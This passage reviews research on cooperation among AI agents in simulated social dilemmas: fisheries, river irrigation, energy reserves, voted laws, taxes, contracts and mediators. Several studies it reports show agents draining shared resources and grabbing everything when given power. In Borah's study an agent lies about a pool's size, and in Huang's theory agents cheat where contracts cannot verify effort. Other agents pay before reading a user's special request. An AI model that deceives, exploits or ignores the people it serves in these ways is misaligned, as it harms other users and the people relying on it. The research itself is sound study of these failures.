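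Huynh and colleagues kept every group in their threshold game at six players and varied the number of users from whom the groups were drawn. Their finding that a larger population helped cooperation therefore does not necessarily contradict the finding that larger groups cooperate less. With only six users, everyone plays in the same group and can copy only its members, among whom the smallest contributor always earns the most. Imitation then favoured Qwen, which often stopped contributing in the last round. When the risk of catastrophe was 90 percent, groups formed through imitation reached their target in 47 percent of games, compared with 76 percent when the researchers picked models at random.

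With as few as seven or eight users, Gemini overtook Qwen at moderate and high risk, because users could now compare themselves with people in other groups. Qwen stayed ahead at low risk. The two studies are therefore compatible, and cooperation benefits when groups are small and users can see how other groups are doing. *Group Selection Promotes Prosocial Prompts in Populations of LLM Agents*, which Huynh and colleagues summarize, applied the idea to prompts. Prompts stayed cooperative when they evolved through competition between groups, but ended in defection when the competition was between individuals.

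Users have a reason to delete any anchoring prompt that costs them money, even if it works well on the agent. Willis and colleagues suggest that developers could build some concern for collective welfare into their models or default prompts, as they already do with safety restrictions. That would help only if users couldn't easily remove it or switch to a model without it.

The simulations show where these pressures lead under the model's assumptions, but they don't predict what will happen when people deploy agents. Real users often can't see what others earn, and they may stay with a familiar product or find switching troublesome. They also don't usually meet at random, and their agents may be able to communicate. The researchers say they chose the settings of the February simulation without systematic tuning. The later tests cover some of those settings, and the gap between groups of 4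 and 64 persists in all of them.

### Starting attitudes and voted rules

An instruction can also lose its influence when the agent replaces it. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025) gave each of ten agents, playing villagers by a lake, an altruistic or selfish starting strategy, such as "Preserve the lake for future generations" or "Take as much as you can before others do". The agents could rewrite these strategies during the simulation.

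In every round, each villager sets a fishing effort between 0 and 1, without being told how the fish reproduce. The villagers see one another's effort and earnings, may punish someone, and vote on a community policy that everyone reads in the next round. They must catch enough to eat without depleting the stock. A run ends when the stock collapses, when the first villager starves, or after 50 rounds.

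The researchers tested seven models in altruistic, selfish and mixed groups of villagers. They ran each combination ten times in a lake where fish multiplied slowly and ten times in one where fish multiplied three times as fast. In the slow lake, groups running on Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o lasted longer when their starting sentences were altruistic, but the smaller models collapsed early whatever their starting sentences. In the fast lake, the smaller models often lasted longer with selfish starting sentences, because altruistic villagers sometimes caught too little and starved. The choice of model explained 28 percent of the variation in survival time in the fast lake, while the starting sentence explained only 2 percent.

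Gupta and colleagues then removed parts of the simulation for three of the models. Groups with neither a shared policy nor information about others' success lasted 16.2 rounds on average. Adding only the information raised the average to 17.6 rounds, while adding only a vote on a policy raised it to 27.1.

The weak effect of learning from successful neighbours makes sense. All ten villagers fish the same lake and each one's catch is proportional to effort, so the highest earner is likely to be the one who has fished hardest. As in Huynh and colleagues' population of six, there is no nearby group that shows more restraint to learn from.

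Voting alone worked best for groups that started selfish, which lasted 38.2 rounds. The altruistic and mixed groups must have averaged only about 21.5. Starvation may explain some of this gap, because a policy of restraint is more useful to villagers who fish too much than to those who already fish too little. The benefit also depended on the model. With voting alone, GPT-4o's groups lasted 16.7 rounds, compared with 32.3 for the other two models.

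The policies often contained a number, so the agents were in effect writing their own anchoring prompts. In the examples from the fast-growing lake, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o agents both began by proposing the maximum effort of 1.0 and called it sustainable. The DeepSeek-R1 agents had lowered their proposal to 0.6 by round 10, while the GPT-4o agents went from 1.0 to 0.9 and 0.8 and reached 0.6 only in round 30. A group can therefore correct a bad anchor if it sees the consequences in time, but it may not have 30 rounds in a slow-growing lake.

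It is unclear how much of the benefit came from the vote and how much from everyone reading the same figure. The researchers could separate the two by giving some groups a policy of 0.6 from the first round, without a vote.

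## Greedy outsiders, enforced rules and changed payoffs

An anchoring prompt only works on agents that read it and act on it. If selfish agents earn more, as they did in the simulations of large groups, users may delete the prompt. An outsider like GovSim's greedy newcomer may never have received the prompt.

A rule that the simulation enforces applies to every agent, regardless of its prompt. Several experiments have added such rules or changed the payoffs, and a few compare these changes directly with prompts. Enforced rules often work better than prompts, but agents sometimes write bad rules, vote down useful ones and misbehave in ways that no rule covers.

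### Returning the catch

*Restitution Over Deterrence*, from the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, added one greedy outsider to a fishing game. The fish stock fell to zero within two or three rounds, despite social pressure from the other agents. The researchers then let the agents vote on sanctions. If a majority voted against an agent, the program immediately returned that agent's catch to the lake. Results improved by a factor of 2.7 to 4.3 across four model families.

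Expelling the outsider and returning the catch later both worked less well. GovSim's arithmetic may explain why. Suppose the lake holds 100 tons, four villagers take 10 tons each and the outsider takes 50.

| Response | Tons left in the lake | Next month's stock | Outsider's catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 20 | 50 |
| Expel the outsider | 10 | 20 | 50 |
| Return the catch a month later | 10 | 70 | 0 |
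| Return the catch immediately | 60 | 100 | 0 |

Expelling the outsider prevents another grab but doesn't repair the damage already done. The villagers would have to stop fishing for three months before the lake was full again. If the outsider had taken 60 tons, no fish would be left and the stock couldn't recover. Returning the fish late is better than not returning them, but they miss a chance to breed.

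Restitution also avoids a common problem with punishment. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, an agent has to spend its own tokens to punish a free-rider, and each token spent takes three from the target. Everyone gains if somebody punishes the free-rider, so each agent would prefer to leave it to the others. In the fishing example, a villager loses nothing by voting to return the catch, and returning it adds 80 tons to next month's lake. But a majority could profit in the same way by voting against someone who took only a fair share, so the rule still depends on the voters' judgment.

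Two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.5, partly restrained the outsider through conversation alone. Unlike restitution, this works only if the outsider responds to what others say.

Agents that design their own rules may not choose an effective sanction. *Internal vs. External* (2026) compares rules that groups agreed on through discussion with rules that an outside optimizer developed. One of the optimizer's rules for a public goods game told players to spend a token punishing anyone who had contributed less than 10. One group instead required everyone to contribute at least 1 percent of their wealth and declared that shortfalls would be deducted automatically. The simulation did not carry out these deductions, so the rule was in practice another prompt that agents read and then decided whether to follow.

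### Laws that agents write and vote on

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, the agents' rules do take effect. Five agents share a fishery, and each needs seven tons of fish a month. An agent starves if it can't cover this from its catch or savings. After each harvest, the agents can propose laws written as short computer programs. Software tests each program on a copy of the game and shows voters what it would do. Laws that win a majority then run automatically every month.

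When fish were plentiful, the share of groups that lasted the year without starvation rose from 52.5 to 75 percent. Each condition had only 40 runs, and the difference was no longer statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

In the hardest version, the lake's capacity shrinks until it can supply only 28 tons a month, which is enough for four agents but not for five, even if everyone behaves well. Law-making hardly helped. Only one group in 40 got through the year without starvation, compared with none when agents couldn't make laws. Removing a member could have solved the problem.

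The agents proposed this but almost always voted it down. Across all versions of the lake, catch limits made up 47 percent of proposals, and 35 percent of those limits passed. Proposals whose preview named an agent to remove made up 17 percent, and fewer than 2 percent of those passed. Many were also harsher than necessary. In the hardest version, 91 of the 118 proposals that named agents to remove would have removed at least two.

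Approval depended heavily on how the ballot presented a law. In a separate test with a fixed law, voters approved a removal 8 percent of the time when the preview named the victim, and 55 percent of the time when the removal would happen later and the preview showed nobody losing their place. Two thirds of those who saw the usual summary of the delayed law mentioned the removal in their reasons, so most of them had noticed it.

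Adding a sentence to the prompt had an even larger effect. Under the worst scarcity, agents accepted their own removal 34 percent of the time. A sentence about duty to the community raised this to 91 percent, while one about self-interest lowered it to 2.5 percent. The wording of a prompt can therefore determine which enforced rules a group ends up with.

Giving the group a treasury of 100 units raised success in the hardest version from 2.5 to 27.5 percent. When the lake is at its smallest and still full, five agents are seven tons short each month, so the treasury could cover the gap for 14 months. But the agents had to pass a law before anyone received anything from the treasury, and 29 of the 40 groups still failed.

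### When one agent can take everything

Rules can also make a commons easier to destroy. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, Borah (2026) had four agents share a pool worth $120 for up to 12 rounds. Whatever they leave doubles each round, up to the original $120. In the equal version, they all choose at once and can take up to $30 each. In the boss version, one agent has the same limit but chooses last, after seeing what the others took. In the king version, the last agent to choose may take everything that remains. In the last version, the king also announces the size of the pool first and can lie about it.

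The table shows the percentage of runs in which the pool lasted all 12 rounds, with five runs per entry.

| Model | Equal agents | Boss | King | King who can lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100 | 100 | 100 | 60 |
| GPT-5 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 100 | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The average falls from 90 percent with equal agents to 47 percent with a boss and 23 percent with a king. A boss can't take more than a worker can, so the order of moves seems to matter by itself.

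It would be easy to conclude that power brings out the models' selfishness, but the payoffs don't support this. An agent that takes $z$ dollars and leaves the pool with $P$ dollars earns

$$\pi = \frac{z}{3} + \frac{P}{4}$$

If three peasants take $15 each from a full pool, $75 remains. A king that takes all of it earns 25 and ends the game, while one that takes $15 earns 20 and the pool refills. Taking everything therefore gains 5 once and gives up about 20 in every later round.

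A selfish king should wait until the last round to take a large share. In the surviving runs that Borah shows, the GPT-4o and o3 kings roughly did this, taking little in the early rounds. GPT-4o mini's king chose badly even for itself, taking 96 percent of what was left, and its groups collapsed in the first round.

### Prompts and taxes on the Amu Darya

Another way to protect a resource is to make overuse unprofitable. In *LLM-augmented empirical game theoretic simulation for social-ecological systems*, Shi, Frantz and colleagues (2025) compared the effects of prompts and a tax in 100-year simulations of the Amu Darya, a river in Central Asia. Nine farming households along the river decide each year how many fields to irrigate, up to ten. Water taken upstream doesn't reach the farms below or the lake where households fish.

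In one approach, three open reasoning models played the farmers, with prompts that told them to be altruistic, balanced or purely self-interested. A second approach used the same prompts but gave the models a simplified game that a language model had created from a description of the basin.

In the third approach, the researchers wrote a detailed payoff formula themselves and added a tax. If neighbouring farmers plan $s_u$ and $s_d$ fields, the upstream farmer pays

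$$\tau\,(s_u+s_d)\,s_u$$

and the downstream farmer pays the same rate on $s_d$. With $\tau=0.25$, two neighbours who plan ten fields each both pay 50, while two who plan two fields each pay only 2.

The next table gives the final budget of the poorest household. The ranges cover the three language models.

| Who chose the fields | Prompt or tax | Poorest household's budget |
|---|---|---|
| Models playing farmers | Self-interested | −7,133 to −1,215 |
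| Models playing farmers | Altruistic | −2,250 to −970 |
| Models playing the simplified game | Self-interested | −3,874 to −895 |
| Models playing the simplified game | Altruistic | −3,122 to −668 |
| Game-solving program | No tax | −246 |
| Game-solving program | Tax, $\tau=0.25$ | 4,042 |
| Game-solving program | Tax, $\tau=1$ | 3,950 |

The altruistic prompt left the poorest household better off than the self-interested prompt did in five of the six combinations of model and approach. But no prompt, including the balanced one, kept that household out of debt. With either tax, every household avoided debt and could both farm and fish.

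Shi and colleagues conclude that prompts are less effective than changing payoffs. Their experiment can't quite show this, because no language model chose how many fields to irrigate in the tax condition. Instead, a program calculated a Nash equilibrium for each pair of neighbours, so its response to the tax was bound to match the theory. Even without the tax, the poorest household under the program did slightly better than the poorest household under any prompt.

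The comparison of the program's results with and without the tax is sound, and it shows that this tax would protect the river if farmers calculated perfectly. But in the simplified game, the language models kept irrigating as their debts grew and never chose zero fields, so they might well mishandle a tax too. A fairer test would charge the tax to farmers played by the same models.

### Overuse without greed

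A tax makes sense if agents overuse a resource because overuse benefits them. In *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), it probably didn't. Four copies of a model play electricity users that have a surplus by day and draw on a shared reserve at night. Each has to keep its own supply going. They can't communicate or make rules. The reserve refills fastest when it is half full, so draining it also slows its recovery.

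GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Grok 4.3 all preserved the reserve when demand was no higher than the fastest rate at which it could replenish. When demand was 20 percent above that rate, the agents would have had to cut demand by a sixth to match it. Instead, their early requests averaged 21 percent more than the reserve could replace. The reserve fell below its most productive level between rounds 5 and 7, and the agents' own supply later suffered.

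Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also calculated that self-interested users would preserve the reserve if they valued each round at 95 percent of the one before. The models behaved more like users who care much less about the future. The researchers call this a coordination failure because a better outcome was possible without anyone becoming less selfish. A stated limit might have prevented it, but they didn't test one.

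Agents that serve different users can also fail by doing too little. *Worse Together* gave teams of agents a shared computing budget that was too small for all their users' jobs. Claude Opus 5 achieved 30 percent of the best possible result with one agent per user, compared with 64 percent when a single agent served everyone. As teams of Claude Sonnet 5 agents grew from four to sixteen, the share of agents that did anything fell from 66 to 10 percent. Adding a lead agent told to rank jobs by value improved the results of Claude teams of every size.

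*Worse Together* also tested instructions and enforced checks on a similar problem. Agents arranged a group booking or food order in which one user had a special request, such as paying a larger share. The agents often paid before reading the message about this request. House rules against paying early or overriding others helped Claude teams, but the teams still performed well below a single coordinator. The researchers then reran failed orders with a check that blocked payment until the agent had read its messages. Opus 5 honoured the request in 73 percent of these reruns, compared with 46 percent without the check.

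In a simulated clinic, however, instructions were enough. Agents had to book urgent patients into a full calendar by moving routine appointments. The most effective instructions told them not to offer urgent patients any alternative to a same-day visit, to act on information from relatives, and to book before ending the call. Opus 5's success rate rose from 71 to 95 percent, above the coordinator's 84 percent.

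The difference probably comes from what the agents were missing. In the clinic, at least one of Opus 5's agents usually had all the facts about a patient it failed to book, so a clear procedure helped. An agent that pays before a message arrives can't use the message, however good its prompt is.

Giving every agent the same text can itself make a group perform worse. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents could complete up to eight jobs. Groups running on a model called Sol completed an average of 6.0 jobs without a number in the prompt, 5.1 when all nine agents received the same number, and 7.3 when each received a different number. The two conditions with numbers used the same set of prompts and differed only in how the prompts were distributed among the groups. An anchor that works well for one agent may therefore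 work badly when it pushes a whole group in the same direction.

### Contracts, mediators and reputations

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of changing the rules. It tested six models, each told to maximize its own points, in four social dilemmas with two or three players.

One of these is a prisoner's dilemma in which players earn 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. A lone defector earns 3 and the other player earns nothing. If the players sign a contract that makes a lone defector pay the other player 2, the defector ends up with 1 and the cooperator with 2. Each player then does better by cooperating, whatever the other does.

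A mediator can reach the same result without payments. Players know its plan in advance and can let it choose for them. It could cooperate for both players if both delegate, and defect for a player who delegates alone. A player can then delegate without being exploited, and gains nothing by refusing.

The agents proposed the contracts and mediators themselves and voted on which to use. In another condition they played repeatedly with the same partner, and in a fourth they changed partners each round and saw their new partner's record. The table shows average payoffs on a scale where 0 means everyone defects and 1 means everyone cooperates. The last column shows results from a simulation in which users switch to the models that earn the most.

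| Rule | All models equally common | After users switch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 | – |
| Reputation, with earlier partners' records too | 0.23 | – |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Switching removed what little cooperation there was without a rule, but it increased cooperation under repetition, mediation or contracts, because models that used the rule well earned more than those that didn't.

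Reputation did badly partly because the models cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record yet. Adding the records of earlier partners made things worse.

These games have no resource to exhaust, and the program always enforces the contract. The prisoner's dilemma also offers only two actions, so cheating is easy to define. In a fishery, the contract has to set a catch limit, and the right limit changes with the stock.

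### What rules leave out

Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*, argue that rules can't replace agents with some concern for others. Their theory starts from the fact that a rule can respond only to what somebody can verify. Suppose a player earns $u_c$ by cooperating and more, $u_d$, by secretly cheating. If both leave the same record, the rule must add the same payment $t$ to each:

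$$(u_d+t)-(u_c+t)=u_d-u_c>0$$

Players still gain by cheating, no matter how large the fine. The general theorem assumes that every available rule leaves some situations like this, in which selfish players won't reach the best outcome. Some loss of welfare follows almost immediately from that assumption. Experiments are needed to measure how much is lost in practice.

Huang and colleagues ran 900 simulations of the GovSim fishery with five models, including GPT-5.4, and compared prompts and rules directly. Agents either made no contract, agreed on one that nobody enforced, or agreed on one that another model turned into a program. The selfish prompt told agents to maximize their own catch, while the prosocial prompt told them to maximize the group's and explained that if they caught 10 fish and the others caught 40, "you get 50 as reward".

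In the version of the lake where the stock doubles each month and a group can catch at most 600 tons, changing all five agents from selfish to prosocial added about 120 tons to the catch and about four months of survival. Unenforced contracts added about 32 tons, while enforced ones reduced the catch by about 28. Enforcement helped selfish groups survive 8.3 months instead of 6.2, but the agents set their limits too low, and enforcement made these bad anchors harder to ignore. One group of GPT-4o agents allowed each fisherman only 1.5 tons a month until the lake had recovered to 75 tons. Agents renegotiated in only 12 percent of the rounds in which their law was inefficient.

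In a second experiment, pairs of agents played a prisoner's dilemma in which they also chose how much effort to put in. Contracts could cover their actions but not their effort. The table shows the percentage of games that ended in the best possible joint outcome, averaged over the five models.

| Prompt | No contract | Unenforced contract | Enforced contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 0 | 10 | 39 |
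| No added goal | 9 | 89 | 87 |
| Prosocial | 99.5 | 100 | 99.9 |

With selfish agents, even enforced contracts left most games short of the best outcome. But counting games this way exaggerates the loss because a near miss counts as a complete failure. For example, in a game built the same way, two players bound to cooperate earn 10 each if both work hard. If only one does, that player earns 7 and the other 12, and if neither does, they earn 6 each. A selfish player should therefore work hard only if the other won't. Two such players would together earn 19 instead of 20, yet the game would count as a failure. The models did worse than that, as selfish agents with enforced contracts earned 63 percent of what prosocial agents earned without any contract.

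In the middle row, models without an added goal did about as well with an unenforced contract as with an enforced one. But their prompt told them to honour their commitment, so some of this may be obedience to an instruction rather than respect for an agreement.

The prosocial prompt also tells each agent that it will receive the whole group's catch, although the simulation still credits it only with its own. A completely selfish agent that believed this would behave the same way as one that cared about the group. The prompt is therefore closer to a change in the stated payoffs than to a moral appeal.

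To measure concern for others without such a prompt, Huang and colleagues model an agent as maximizing

$$V_i = u_i + \lambda W$$

where $u_i$ is its own payoff, $W$ is the total for everyone, and $\lambda$ is the weight it gives to that total. In the prisoner's dilemma from CoopEval, defecting gains a player 1 and costs the group 1, so any $\lambda$ above 1 is enough for cooperation. The estimate for GPT-4o was about 4, but for the other four models it was close to zero. If their model of choice is right, most of these agents would exploit whatever a contract left uncovered.

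A single selfish agent can still ruin a resource it shares with prosocial agents and end up better off than the others. Huang and colleagues suggest that agents could inspect one another's code before agreeing to work together. That would require a rule about who may join and a way to enforce it.
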